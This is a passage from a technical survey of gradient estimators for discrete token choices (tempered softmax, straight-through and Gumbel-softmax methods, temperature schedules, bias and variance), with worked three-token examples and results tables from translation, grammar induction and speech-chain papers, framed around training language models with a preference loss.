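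Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, proves that moving the logits by some distance moves the softmax probabilities by at most 1/(2τ) times that distance, half of what many earlier analyses had assumed. The ratio of the two distances comes arbitrarily close to this limit when two tokens each hold almost half the probability. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) derives the reason for τ = 1. If the logits move in a direction v, then vᵀJv, where J is the Jacobian of the softmax, is the variance of v's entries when one draws a token from the softmax distribution p. That variance is zero when one token holds all the probability and can be largest when two tokens share it equally.

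At low τ, a few near-tied positions can therefore dominate the gradient of a long response. Clipping the gradient's norm limits the step size, but it also shrinks the useful contributions from other positions by the same factor. Raising τ helps both the near-tied positions and the others, but it means training on a softer approximation of the output. A later section measures the resulting bias.

### Relaxed greedy decoding in 2017

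Goyal and colleagues used a tempered softmax, which they called a peaked softmax, to solve the translation problem described earlier, in which the error at "barks" could not correct the choice of "dog". They modified scheduled sampling, a training procedure that sometimes feeds a model its own previous prediction instead of the correct word, so that it learns to continue from its mistakes. Their version feeds the soft embedding of that prediction, which lets the gradient through. The model still outputs ordinary words, chosen by argmax.

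Goyal and colleagues tested this on German-to-English translation and on named entity recognition, which labels the names of people, places and organisations in German text. Both models were small recurrent networks. The translation model chose among 32,000 words and the labelling model among 10 labels. Training began with correct words only and gradually shifted towards the model's own predictions. For each method, they ran several random starts and reported the test score of the run that did best on validation data.

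The table shows entity F1, which combines precision and recall, and translation BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. Higher is better for both. The sampled versions add Gumbel noise to the logits, as the next section explains.

| Previous prediction fed to the model | Entities, greedy | Entities, sampled | Translation, greedy | Translation, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single word or label | 54.83 | 54.60 | 19.85 | 19.69 |
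| Soft embedding, fixed τ | 55.88 | 56.25 | 20.28 | 19.69 |
| Soft embedding, annealed τ | 56.33 | 54.20 | 20.18 | 20.60 |

Standard training on correct words alone reached 53.32 and 19.11. The soft embedding beat the single token in six of eight comparisons, tied once and lost once. Goyal and colleagues take the good results with annealing, which lowers τ during training, as a sign that a smoother loss helps early on. The table supports this only weakly, since annealing beat a fixed temperature in two columns and lost in the other two.

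Stability depended on more than τ. Feeding the model only its own soft predictions from the start worked with 10 labels but made training unstable with a vocabulary of 32,000 words. With annealing, results were sensitive to how quickly predictions replaced the correct words. The soft embedding needs a matrix multiplication where an ordinary model does a lookup, but the models ran at similar speeds on GPUs.

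A later replication found no benefit. Xu, Niu and Carpuat (2019), in *Differentiable Sampling with Flexible Reference Word Order for Neural Machine Translation*, compared the method with ordinary scheduled sampling on three translation tasks, with five random seeds each:

| Task | Standard training | Scheduled sampling | With the soft choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 27.41 | 27.47 | 27.30 |
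| English to German | 22.64 | 22.56 | 22.47 |
| Vietnamese to English | 23.59 | 23.97 | 23.68 |

The differences between the last two columns are no larger than the variation between seeds. On the same German–English data, Xu and colleagues' standard model scored eight points higher than Goyal and colleagues' did, so part of the original gain may have come from a weak baseline that left more errors to correct. The replication also fine-tuned models that had already finished standard training.

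Xu and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the loss. Scheduled sampling compares the model's third word with the reference's third word even if the model has inserted an extra word earlier, so a gradient through the word choice can be misleading. Their method lets each reference word match any position in the output and sends a softmax gradient through the model's word choices at a fixed temperature of 1. It beat standard training by 0.5 to 1.0 BLEU, but it changes both the loss and the sampling, so the comparison doesn't show how much the gradient contributed. A preference loss on a whole response avoids the problem of mismatched positions because the reward model doesn't compare words position by position.

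### Fixed, annealed and learned temperatures

A fixed temperature is the easiest to tune. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, kept τ at 1 while training small networks to predict the bottom half of a handwritten digit from the top half, and found annealing unnecessary. Havrylov and Titov (2017), in *Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games*, tried values from 0.5 to 2.0 in steps of 0.1 and chose 1.2. In their game, a sender network describes an image in up to 14 symbols from a vocabulary of 10,000, and a receiver picks that image out of 128. The value of 1.2 transfers poorly to a full softmax replacement because their final method passes single symbols forward and uses the softmax only for the gradient, so a high temperature doesn't mix symbols together in the message.

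Annealing starts with a high temperature, at which many tokens get a usable gradient, and ends with a low one, at which the mixture is close to a single token. For a model that compresses and reconstructs images of digits, Jang and colleagues used

τ = max(0.5, exp(−rt))

where t is the training step. They tried r = 0.0001 and r = 0.00001, updated τ every 500 or 1,000 steps, and picked the best combination on validation data. They stopped at 0.5 because the variance of the gradient grows as τ falls, and they report that a variety of schedules worked well. Nel's schedule for text falls linearly.

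A schedule has an effect only if the run is long enough to complete it. With the formula above, τ reaches 0.5 after about 6,900 steps with the larger r and about 69,300 steps with the smaller one. A run of 2,500 steps with the smaller r would end at τ = 0.975, which is practically no annealing.

In Kemal and Lieck (2026), *Hierarchical Token Merging with Recursive Autoencoders for Unsupervised Grammar Induction*, training ends well before the temperature schedule does. Their model builds a tree over a sentence by repeatedly merging neighbouring parts, and a softmax supplies the gradient through the choice of where to split. Their configuration lowers τ from 2.0 to 0.5 over 10,000 steps, but the base models train for only 2,500, so τ falls only to about 1.63. The learning rate shortens the effective schedule further, because it starts to decay at step 1,500, when τ is still about 1.78, and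 is near zero by the end of training. Kemal and Lieck state all this and describe it as the exploratory part of the schedule, but a reader who saw only the hyperparameter table might conclude that the models had trained at 0.5.

In the three-token example, stopping τ at 1.63 instead of 0.5 would leave A's weight at 0.49 instead of 0.72 and B's derivative at 0.10 instead of 0.27. Logging τ next to the learning rate makes this mistake easy to spot. τ should reach its final value while the learning rate is still high enough for the model to adapt.

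One can also let the network learn the temperature. Havrylov and Titov compute it at every symbol from the sender's hidden state h:

1/τ = log(1 + exp(wᵀh)) + τ₀

The vector w is learned, and the constant τ₀ keeps the temperature τ below 1/τ₀. The best τ₀ was 0.2, which caps the temperature at 5, and results changed little as long as τ₀ stayed below 1. The main benefit of learning the temperature was less searching for a good value, though it also improved communication success by 0.8% on average over the tuned fixed value.

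When a softmax fully replaces the argmax, learning the temperature during preference training can raise the surrogate's score without changing the text. In the three-token example, the mean score is 0.384 at τ = 0.5 and peaks at 0.440 near τ = 1.4. Gradient ascent on the score would raise τ to that point without changing any logit, and greedy decoding would still return A. Jang and colleagues interpret a learned temperature as a form of entropy regularisation, because it lets training adjust how confident the samples are. A fixed or scheduled temperature prevents training from raising the score this way.

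### Training on mixtures and running on single tokens

A reward model can take a mixture of tokens as input during training, but the text shown to users must be made of single tokens. Havrylov and Titov found that communication success dropped by up to 20% when they trained on mixtures and then switched to single symbols. They give two causes. A list of real-valued weights can carry much more information than one symbol, so the sender learns to use detail that is lost after the switch. The receiver also processes the message one symbol at a time, so small changes in its inputs can add up to very different internal states.

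The gap did not hurt results in every experiment. Jang and colleagues also trained on mixtures and evaluated on one-hot vectors, and their test loss on image reconstruction was 101.5, compared with 107.8 when they passed one-hot vectors forward during training. Their networks made only 20 ten-way choices per image, and none of those choices fed into another. Kemal and Lieck, whose choices do build on one another, found the reverse. Their median base model produced grammatically valid trees for 44% of held-out sentences after training on mixtures of the possible splits, and for 55% after training on single splits. Individual models ranged from 1% to 100% depending on the random seed, so this difference is suggestive at best.

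With a preference loss, the gap appears as a reward that rises during training while the text stays the same. Raising B's logit from 1.5 to 1.9 at τ = 1 increases the mixture's score from 0.436 to 0.504, but greedy decoding still picks A, which scores 0.2. A low temperature narrows the gap only when one token has a clear lead. With B's logit at 1.9 and τ = 0.1, the mixture still scores 0.388.

Annealing can't guarantee that the model settles on one token either, because training can adjust the logits to offset the lower temperature. Suppose the reward model overrates mixtures, so that 3p_A p_B is added to the weighted score instead of subtracted. The best mixture is then about 38% A and 62% B, with a score of 1.34, although no single token scores above 0.9. The model produces this mixture at any temperature τ if B's logit exceeds A's by 0.48τ. As τ falls, training can preserve the mixture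 by bringing the two logits closer together, and it ends at a near tie, where the gradient is most erratic.

The remedy is to decode ordinary text from each checkpoint during training, score it with the same reward model and plot that score beside the mixture's. A widening gap between the curves means the model is improving its mixtures faster than its text. Havrylov and Titov removed the mismatch by passing single symbols forward and using the softmax only in the backward pass.

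## Keeping the discrete token and softening only the gradient

The straight-through estimator passes the chosen token to the reward model as a one-hot vector and uses the derivative of a softmax only in the backward pass. The reward model then scores the same kind of text that users will read, which removes the gap between a mixture's score and a token's score. *Notes on Latent Structure Models and SPIGOT* (2019) lists two alternatives for a network with an argmax: replace the argmax with a smooth function, as in the previous section, or make the choice random.

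*Token Encoding for Semantic Recovery* (Hu, Wang and Li, 2026) trains a language model to rewrite image descriptions so that the meaning survives when a bad radio link loses some of the tokens. A sentence-embedding network scores the result. Hu, Wang and Li chose the straight-through estimator because, they argue, soft embeddings are unlike the inputs that network was trained on, so its scores for them would be a misleading signal.

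### The estimator line by line

The method takes three lines of code, plus the call to the reward model:

```
soft  = softmax(z / tau)
hard  = one_hot(argmax(z))
y     = hard - stopgrad(soft) + soft
score = reward_model(y @ E)
```

Here z holds the logits, E is the reward model's embedding matrix and @ is matrix multiplication. The function stopgrad returns its input unchanged in the forward pass and has a derivative of zero in the backward pass. In the three-token example at τ = 1, each term has the following value and derivative:

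| Term | Value | Derivative with respect to the logits |
|---|---|---|
| soft | (0.574, 0.348, 0.078) | The softmax Jacobian |
| hard | (1, 0, 0) | Zero |
| stopgrad(soft) | (0.574, 0.348, 0.078) | Zero |
| y | (1, 0, 0) | The softmax Jacobian |

The two copies of soft cancel in the forward pass and leave the one-hot vector, up to rounding error. In the backward pass only the last copy has a derivative, so the library computes the gradient as if y were soft. The code has to multiply y by the embedding matrix, because looking up A's embedding by its number would give the same score but no gradient. Hu and colleagues apply the same formula to the hard and soft embeddings instead of the token weights, which gives the same result because the embedding is linear in the weights.

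The reward model receives only A and returns 0.2, so the loss is 0.854, exactly as with a plain argmax. The derivative of the loss with respect to y is (−0.115, −0.517, −0.057), as before. Multiplying it by the softmax Jacobian gives a gradient of 0.078 for A, −0.093 for B and 0.015 for C. B's logit therefore rises even though B was not in the reward model's input. With a step size of 1, the logged loss stays at 0.854 until B overtakes A at the third step, when it drops to 0.513.

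The original version of the estimator uses the identity matrix in place of the argmax's derivative, rather than the softmax Jacobian, so the gradient for the logits is (−0.115, −0.517, −0.057). All three logits rise, and one step narrows the gap between A and B by 0.40 instead of 0.17. The identity matrix doesn't depend on probability, so a one-in-a-million token would get the same update as B if its entry in the derivative were the same. The softmax Jacobian scales each token's update by its probability. With a vocabulary of 32,000, this limits the influence of thousands of improbable tokens whose derivatives may be unreliable.

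Niculae and colleagues warn that automatic gradient checks can't test such code. A gradient check nudges each logit and measures the change in the loss, which is zero here, so correct code fails the check. They recommend unit tests that compare the computed gradient with one worked out by hand, such as the one above.

### Extrapolating from the current token

Without a random draw, the reward model scores only the current top token. Backpropagation gives the slope of the score at A's embedding, and the estimator extrapolates along this slope to B's embedding. The extrapolation is exact for the linear score in the example but not for a neural reward model.

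The term 3y_A y_B from the previous section, which is zero for every single token, shows how wrong the gradient can be. At A, its derivative with respect to B's weight is 3, so subtracting the term from the score lowers B's apparent value from 0.9 to −2.1. The derivative of the score with respect to B's logit falls from 0.162 to −0.52, whereas the tempered softmax at τ = 1 gave −0.02 with the same score. Training pushes B down, A remains the top token, and the next step repeats the mistake because the reward model never scores B itself. If the term is added instead, each token looks far too good from the other, and the greedy output can switch between them indefinitely.

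Niculae and colleagues interpret the straight-through estimator as supervised learning with a guessed label. The guess comes from one gradient step on the downstream loss, starting from the current one-hot vector. For the identity version of the estimator, with the original linear score and a step size of 1, the guess is (1.115, 0.517, 0.057). Training then moves the logits towards this guess, whether or not it lowers the loss. A variant called SPIGOT first projects the guess onto the nearest probability vector, here about (0.80, 0.20, 0). The gradient becomes (0.20, −0.20, 0), which moves only the logits of A and B. The projected guess still depends entirely on the slope at A.

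### Drawing a token with Gumbel noise

The reward model can score B directly if training sometimes draws B. Sampling from the model's probabilities makes this possible, but an ordinary sampling routine doesn't express the draw as a function of the logits that can be softened. The Gumbel-max trick does this by taking the argmax of the logits plus random noise, and a softmax can then approximate that argmax.

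The trick follows from a race between the tokens. Let θ_j = exp(z_j), draw a number U_j uniformly between 0 and 1 for each token, and give the token the finishing time

T_j = −log(U_j)/θ_j

The probability that T_j exceeds t is exp(−θ_j t), so tokens with higher logits tend to finish sooner. Token j wins if it finishes at some time t and every other token finishes later. Adding up over all possible times gives

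P(j wins) = ∫ θ_j exp(−θ_j t) Π_{k≠j} exp(−θ_k t) dt = θ_j / Σ_k θ_k

with the integral running from zero to infinity. The result is the softmax probability p_j. In the example, the rates θ are 7.39, 4.48 and 1, so B wins with probability 4.48/12.87, or about 35%.

Taking the negative logarithm of every time turns the shortest time into the largest number:

−log T_j = z_j + g_j, where g_j = −log(−log U_j)

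Each g_j has a standard Gumbel distribution, so adding independent Gumbel noise to each logit and taking the argmax samples exactly from the model's distribution. *A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions* (Huijben, Kool and colleagues, 2022) also shows that multiplying the noise by a constant is equivalent to sampling at that temperature. With the noise at half strength, B comes up 27% of the time, and with no noise the draw is always the greedy choice.

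### The Gumbel-softmax and its straight-through version

Replacing the argmax over the noisy logits with a tempered softmax gives the Gumbel-softmax:

y_j = exp((z_j + g_j)/τ) / Σ_k exp((z_k + g_k)/τ)

Jang and colleagues introduced the Gumbel-Softmax distribution in 2016, and Maddison and colleagues discovered it independently under the name Concrete distribution. All the randomness is in the Gumbel noise g, so for a fixed draw of g the output is a smooth function of the logits and backpropagation works as usual.

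If one draw of the noise is (−0.3, 0.9, 0.2), the noisy logits are (1.7, 2.4, 0.2), and B now has the largest. The Gumbel-softmax passes the reward model the mixture (0.31, 0.62, 0.07) at τ = 1, or (0.20, 0.79, 0.01) at τ = 0.5. The straight-through version passes B alone and uses the mixture only for the derivative. *Beyond ReinMax* (2026) writes the straight-through gradient as the product of the derivative of the loss at the one-hot vector and the derivative of the softmax at the noisy logits. For this draw at τ = 1, the product is 0.053 for A, −0.068 for B and 0.015 for C.

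The temperature τ does not affect which token is drawn, because dividing all the noisy logits by the same positive number preserves their order. B is drawn 35% of the time whether τ is 0.1 or 2. This holds only if the code adds the noise before it divides by τ. Code that divides first also changes the sampling temperature, so at τ = 0.1 it would draw B less than 1% of the time and behave almost like the deterministic version. Counting how often each token is drawn over a few thousand draws reveals the error.

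The noise also changes the objective. The straight-through Gumbel-softmax computes the true loss of a sample, and in the example these losses average 0.740, which is the sampled objective from the first section. The deterministic version computes the greedy loss, 0.854. Huijben and colleagues found that papers often don't state how they run the model after training, and that those that do mostly drop the noise and take the argmax. As shown earlier, the greedy output of a model trained with the noise can stay the same while its sampled average improves.

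Drawing the token at random, so that B is sometimes chosen, reduces the error from extrapolating from A but doesn't remove it. Suppose the score again has 3y_A y_B subtracted, and the backward pass uses the noise-free softmax at τ = 1. The derivative of the score with respect to B's logit is then −0.52 when the draw is A, 0.76 when it is B and 0.16 when it is C. The average, weighted by how often each draw occurs, is −0.02. This is much closer to the true value of 0.162 than the −0.52 from A alone, but it still has the wrong sign.

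Noise provides information only about tokens the model already samples with some frequency. If A's logit exceeds B's by 5 and C has negligible probability, the model samples B in about 0.7% of draws. In the other draws, B's gradient is still extrapolated from A.

### The four variants compared

Two independent decisions, whether to add noise and whether to pass a single token forward, produce four methods:

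| Method | What the reward model reads | Objective it approximates | What τ affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft argmax | A fixed mixture of tokens | The greedy loss, more closely as τ falls | The mixture and the gradient |
| Straight-through argmax | The most probable token | The greedy loss | The gradient only |
| Gumbel-softmax | A random mixture of tokens | The average loss over samples, more closely as τ falls | The mixture and the gradient |
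| Straight-through Gumbel-softmax | One sampled token | The average loss over samples | The gradient only |

*Understanding the Mechanics of SPIGOT* (2020) places the Gumbel-softmax between surrogate gradients and relaxations, because the same noisy softmax can serve in both the forward and backward passes or in the backward pass alone. PyTorch's Gumbel-softmax function offers both options.

Huijben and colleagues cite a theoretical upper limit on τ for the version that passes mixtures forward. If τ is at most 1/(N − 1), where N is the number of options, the distribution of mixtures has no peak away from the single tokens. The limit is 0.5 for three tokens but about 0.00003 for 32,000, and a τ that low would make the gradient almost zero nearly everywhere. The values that work best in experiments are often higher. Most papers in their review either fix τ between 0.1 and 1.0, with or without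 the straight-through step, or lower it from a starting value between 1 and 5 to a final value between 0.1 and 0.5.

Jang and colleagues' experiments on handwritten digits show the effect of the noise in the backward pass. They compared the two Gumbel methods with an older straight-through estimator that draws a random category but takes its derivative from the noise-free probabilities. The table gives the test loss with ten-way choices (lower is better).

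| Method | Predicting half a digit | Compressing and reconstructing a digit |
|---|---|---|
| Older straight-through | 61.8 | 110.9 |
| Straight-through Gumbel-softmax | 59.7 | 107.8 |
| Gumbel-softmax | 59.0 | 101.5 |

They attribute the older method's weakness to a mismatch between the forward and backward passes. In the draw above, the reward model receives B, but the noise-free softmax puts 57% of its weight on A. The noisy softmax puts 62% on B, so its derivative is taken at a point closer to the token the reward model scored.

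Passing mixtures forward worked better in both of these comparisons, but it failed badly in *GeoMotionGPT* (2026), which converts motion into a sequence of tokens from a set of 512 for a language model to read. Removing only the straight-through step made late training unstable, raised the final reconstruction loss from 0.3589 to 0.9908, and left 323 of the 512 tokens unused. At inference the system takes the argmax without noise, so the network that rebuilds the motion has to work from single tokens after being trained on mixtures.

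Kemal and Lieck also tested a plain argmax with no surrogate gradient, on the same 24 random seeds as the other two versions of their grammar model. The model could still learn because a separate smooth score over all possible trees provides a gradient. Its median share of valid trees was 33%, lower than with mixtures and much lower than with the straight-through Gumbel-softmax. The straight-through models were better at finding structure, but they reproduced a median of only 15% of input sentences exactly, compared with 23% for the plain argmax. Kemal and Lieck then combined the better models from each set and trained a new model on their joint output. The share of valid trees in these final models reached 99% with either the plain argmax or the straight-through version, and 95% with mixtures.

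Niculae and colleagues also summarise a 2020 comparison by Mihaylova and colleagues on a task where the correct discrete structure is known. Surrogate gradients and relaxations reached similar final performance. Relaxations seemed to converge faster and depend less on the starting point, while straight-through methods were better at recovering the correct structure. A model trained for alignment has to produce discrete output, which favours the straight-through methods, but none of these experiments involved a preference loss.

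### TokenChain

Speech research has the most direct comparison of straight-through argmax and straight-through Gumbel-softmax on text tokens. A speech recogniser transcribes speech, and a speech generator reconstructs the speech from the transcript. If the transcript is wrong, the reconstruction should differ from the original, so the generator's error can help train the recogniser. Because the transcript consists of discrete symbols, a straight-through estimator is used to pass the gradient back through it to the recogniser.

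Tjandra, Sakti and Nakamura (2018), in *End-to-End Feedback Loss in Speech Chain Framework via Straight-Through Estimator*, built the first version, with transcripts spelled in 32 characters. They trained on newspaper text read aloud and added the generator's error to the recogniser's ordinary loss on correct transcripts. They chose τ for each method from 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2 using development data. Without the feedback from the generator, the recogniser got 6.43% of characters wrong. When it predicted each character from the correct preceding ones, the feedback lowered this to 5.75% with the argmax and 5.70% with the Gumbel-softmax. When it continued from its own greedy output, the rates were 5.84% and 5.88% respectively. The feedback clearly helped, but the two estimators did not differ meaningfully.

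*TokenChain* (Wang and Nakamura, 2025) rebuilt the loop with language-model components, and both speech and text are now discrete. The recogniser converts speech tokens, which mainly encode the spoken words, into text from a vocabulary of 5,000 tokens. The generator, a LLaMA-style language model, predicts the speech tokens from that text. The gradient of its cross-entropy loss passes back through the text to the recogniser. A third model turns speech tokens into audio for evaluation only.

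Both TokenChain and its predecessor set the derivative of the one-hot vector with respect to the recogniser's probabilities to the identity. Backpropagation then continues from the probabilities to the logits, which gives the softmax version of the estimator described above. Wang and Nakamura say they added the Gumbel version to lower variance, but the argmax version has no sampling noise to reduce. Their notation also does not specify whether the Gumbel runs pass forward the noisy argmax, as is usual, or the noise-free one. If they pass forward the noise-free one, the noise would affect only the gradient, and the generator would never receive a sampled transcript.

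Wang and Nakamura first trained both models on 100 hours of audiobook recordings from LibriSpeech. They then ran the loop for up to 20 epochs, either on all 960 hours of LibriSpeech or on recorded talks from TED-LIUM. The weight on the generator's loss began at 0.001 and rose over the first few epochs, so that early errors would not outweigh the recogniser's own loss. They tested the Gumbel-softmax at fixed temperatures τ of 1.5, 1.0 and 0.75, and with τ falling from 2.0 to 0.1 over ten epochs. They trained the baseline the same way, but without feedback from the generator.

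The table shows the recogniser's word error rate on test data, after 12 epochs for LibriSpeech and at the end of training for TED-LIUM. "Clean" and "other" are LibriSpeech's easier and harder recordings.

| Method | LibriSpeech clean | LibriSpeech other | TED-LIUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 5.0 | 13.8 | 13.5 |
| Straight-through argmax | 4.5 | 13.2 | 13.0 |
| Gumbel, τ from 2.0 to 0.1 | 4.4 | 12.8 | 12.6 |
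| Gumbel, τ = 1.5 | 4.5 | 12.8 | 12.7 |
| Gumbel, τ = 1.0 | 4.6 | 13.1 | 12.6 |
| Gumbel, τ = 0.75 | 4.5 | 13.1 | 12.6 |

Every version with feedback beat the baseline on all three test sets. The best Gumbel setting beat the argmax by 0.1 to 0.4 points, which is small for single runs. Wang and Nakamura report a 56% reduction in errors on TED-LIUM, but they measure it from the 29.0% error rate before any training on the talks. Ordinary training lowers the rate to 13.5%, and feedback lowers it by another 0.9 points, about 7% of the remaining errors.

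They also estimate that feedback reaches the baseline's final accuracy with about 40% fewer epochs and 40% less compute. The reduction in compute must be smaller than 40%, because each step of the loop also runs and trains the generator.

The generator's results are harder to explain. Wang and Nakamura synthesised audio from its output, transcribed the audio with the recogniser Whisper and counted the wrong words:

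| Method | LibriSpeech | TED-LIUM |
|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | 11.78 | 10.15 |
| Straight-through argmax | 10.41 | 7.50 |
| Gumbel, τ from 2.0 to 0.1 | 12.73 | 7.85 |
| Gumbel, τ = 1.5 | 11.37 | 7.88 |
| Gumbel, τ = 1.0 | 13.40 | 7.05 |
| Gumbel, τ = 0.75 | 15.52 | 7.88 |

On TED-LIUM, every version improved on the starting generator, but that generator had never trained on the talks, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the loop and how much from seeing new data. On LibriSpeech, the argmax did best, and three of the four Gumbel settings made the generator worse.

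Wang and Nakamura conclude that a sharp Gumbel-softmax weakens the text's control over the generated speech. In a straight-through method, however, τ enters only the recogniser's gradient, so it can affect the generator only through the transcripts the trained recogniser produces. The recognisers trained at τ = 1.5 and τ = 0.75 had almost the same error rates on LibriSpeech, yet their generators scored 11.37 and 15.52. On TED-LIUM the same two temperatures tied at 7.88, and the value between them did best. With one result per setting, variation between runs could explain much of this pattern.

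## Measuring and reducing the bias of the surrogate gradient

A surrogate gradient is biased if its average over many draws differs from the true gradient, and it has variance if single draws scatter around that average. A larger batch reduces the variance but not the bias. The usual reference for measuring bias is the gradient of the average reward over sampled tokens, because the gradient of the greedy loss is zero.

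Let f(i) be the reward if token i comes out. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging Discrete and Backpropagation*, write the derivative of the average reward J with respect to logit z_k as

∂J/∂z_k = Σ_i Σ_j p_j (f(i) − f(j)) ∂p_i/∂z_k

where p is the softmax at τ = 1. Each token's change in probability counts in proportion to how far its reward lies above the average. The exact sum needs a reward score for every token. Surrogates avoid this by estimating f(i) − f(j) as a slope of the reward model times the step from token j to token i. A soft argmax takes the slope at the mixture p, and the straight-through estimator takes it at the drawn token.

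### When the gradient is exact

If the reward is linear in the one-hot vector, its slope is the same everywhere, so the slope times any step equals the resulting change in reward. At τ = 1, the soft argmax then gives the exact gradient, as does every draw of the straight-through estimator with a noise-free softmax. In the three-token example, the gradient for B's logit is 0.162 whichever token the model samples. Bias comes from curvature in the reward and from temperatures other than 1.

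The preference loss is slightly curved even when the score is linear. In the example, both methods give an average derivative of the loss with respect to B's logit of −0.083, against a true value of −0.079. This 5% error would hardly matter in training, but curvature inside a deep reward model can cause a much larger error.

Temperature distorts the gradient even for a linear reward, as shown earlier, and some tokens are updated in the wrong direction. For example, a rare fourth token with a score of 0.3 would be below the true average of 0.436, so its logit should fall. At τ = 0.1 the average is only 0.205, so training would raise the logit instead.

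Gumbel noise adds another error, because the noisy softmax is flatter on average than p. In an example with two tokens, a linear reward of 0 for A and 1 for B, and τ = 1, if B has a probability of 1%, its average weight in the noisy mixtures is 3.7%, and the average gradient is 0.028 instead of 0.0099. If B has a probability of 50%, the average gradient is too small, at 0.167 instead of 0.25.

### A reward with misleading slopes

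Let x be the weight on B in a mixture of A and B, and let the reward be

f(x) = −4x³ + 6x² − x

Token A scores f(0) = 0 and token B scores f(1) = 1, so training should favour B. The slope is f′(x) = −12x² + 12x − 1, which is −1 at both ends and 2 in the middle. The reward dips just after A, climbs steeply and comes down slightly before B. When each token has a probability of 0.5, the softmax derivative is 0.25 and the methods disagree about the sign:

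| Method | Where the slope comes from | Estimate of f(1) − f(0) | Gradient for B's logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | No slope, only the two rewards | 1 | +0.25 |
| Soft argmax | The even mixture | 2 | +0.50 |
| Straight-through | The drawn token, A or B | −1 | −0.25 |

The straight-through gradient is the negative of the true one at every probability, so training pushes the probability of B toward zero. The gradient has no variance here because both tokens give the same slope, so a developer who judged the estimator only by the stability of its gradient would miss the error.

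The soft argmax does better in this example, but its result still depends on the starting point. Its gradient is positive only while B's probability is between about 9% and 91%. Training pushes the probability towards zero if it starts below that range, and back down to 91% if it starts above. At 91%, the mixture scores 1.04, more than either token alone.

The same reward equals x + 2x(1 − x)(2x − 1). The second term is zero for both single tokens, so testing on ordinary text would not reveal it. Real reward models may rarely slope the wrong way at both ends, but a slope of zero at both ends is plausible. The reward 3x² − 2x³ has this property, and it also gives A a score of 0 and B a score of 1. A reward model that mostly ignores the weaker token in a mixture would behave this way, and the straight-through estimator would then return a gradient of zero.

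### What lowering the temperature does

The two-token case is simple enough to work out what each Gumbel method computes as τ approaches 0. Shekhovtsov (2021) also used binary choices to analyse the bias of these estimators. Let d be B's logit minus A's, and let ε be the difference between their Gumbel draws. B's weight in the mixture is x = σ((d + ε)/τ), and ε has the density ρ(ε) = σ(ε)(1 − σ(ε)). One draw of the Gumbel-softmax gives the gradient f′(x) x(1 − x)/τ, so the average is

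∫ f′(x) · [x(1 − x)/τ] · ρ(ε) dε

A small change dε changes x by [x(1 − x)/τ] dε, which is the factor already in the integral. Changing the variable from ε to x therefore gives

∫₀¹ f′(x) ρ(ε(x)) dx, with ε(x) = τ log(x/(1 − x)) − d

As τ approaches 0, ε(x) approaches −d for every x between 0 and 1. The density there is ρ(−d) = p(1 − p), where p is B's probability. It moves outside the integral, and the rest is the integral of the slope from A to B:

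p(1 − p) (f(1) − f(0))

This is the true gradient because the noise places the mixture at points all along the path between the tokens, and adding up the slopes along a path gives the difference in height between its ends.

The straight-through version has the same softmax derivative, but the slope comes from the winning token. That slope is f′(0) for every x below one half and f′(1) for every x above it, so the limit is

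p(1 − p) (f′(0) + f′(1))/2

Only the average of the two end slopes remains. The table gives the average and standard deviation of a single draw for the cubic reward at even odds, where the true gradient is +0.250.

| τ | Gumbel-softmax, average | Standard deviation | Straight-through Gumbel-softmax, average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.233 | 0.19 | −0.167 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.251 | 0.36 | −0.215 | 0.18 |
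| 0.1 | 0.250 | 0.96 | −0.248 | 0.59 |
| 0.01 | 0.250 | 3.13 | −0.250 | 2.03 |

For both methods, the variance grows roughly as 1/τ at low temperatures, where a few near ties dominate the gradient. Reducing the Gumbel-softmax's standard error to a tenth of the true gradient takes about 200 draws at τ = 0.5, 1,500 at τ = 0.1 and 16,000 at τ = 0.01. Lowering τ below 0.5 barely reduces the Gumbel-softmax's bias. For the straight-through version, lowering τ increases both the bias and the variance.

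Nel states without proof that the bias of the Gumbel-softmax gradient decreases as τ approaches 0, while the variance increases. The two-token limit supports this for mixtures passed forward, but not for the version Nel recommends, which passes single tokens forward. In Nel's experiments, τ also stayed far from 0, falling only from 2.0 to about 1.82 in 250 steps.

At some temperatures, the Gumbel-softmax gradient can have a higher variance than the policy gradient, although Nel argues that it never does under mild conditions on the reward. For the linear two-token reward at even odds, the policy gradient without a baseline has a standard deviation of 0.25, compared with 0.59 for the Gumbel-softmax gradient at τ = 0.1. With the mean reward as baseline, every sample gives the exact policy gradient, but only because the problem is so small.

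*Soft-Di[M]O* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which trains an image generator through soft embeddings, is less favourable to the straight-through version. It argues that the straight-through Gumbel-softmax has a bias that persists as τ approaches 0 unless one token has all the probability. Its lemma can't show that a bias exists, because it only bounds the bias from above, by a constant times the average distance between the hard and soft embeddings, plus smaller terms. The distance also shrinks with τ, to about 0.35τ for two tokens at even odds, although the "constant" contains the derivative of the soft embedding, which can grow as 1/τ.

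In the two-token limit, the bias vanishes for a linear or quadratic reward, because the average of the end slopes equals f(1) − f(0), but it persists for the cubic reward. Zhu and colleagues are therefore right that lowering τ can't be relied on to remove the bias, but whether it does depends on the reward's shape between tokens.

The paper's other lemma supports the use of soft embeddings. It states that the gap between the reward of the average embedding and the average reward of the tokens is at most half the reward's maximum curvature times the spread of the embeddings. The lemma measures spread in the single direction where it is largest, but the proof needs the total over all directions, which can be much larger. When the model is confident, the embeddings have little spread, so the gap is small.

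A small gap in value does not guarantee that the gradient points in the right direction. In the cubic example with B at 1%, the mixture's reward is −0.009 and the average reward is 0.010, a gap of only 0.019. The soft gradient for B's logit is −0.0087, while the true one is +0.0099, so every step moves the logit the wrong way. Both gradients shrink as A becomes more certain, which makes the bias look negligible in absolute terms.

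### Averaging over the Gumbel noise

Many different noise draws can produce the same token, but the straight-through Gumbel-softmax computes its softmax derivative from only one of them. *Rao-Blackwellizing the Straight-Through Gumbel-Softmax Gradient Estimator* (2020) reduces the gradient estimate's variance by averaging over these draws. The method, often called Gumbel-Rao, first draws the token, then draws K sets of noise consistent with it and averages their softmax derivatives.

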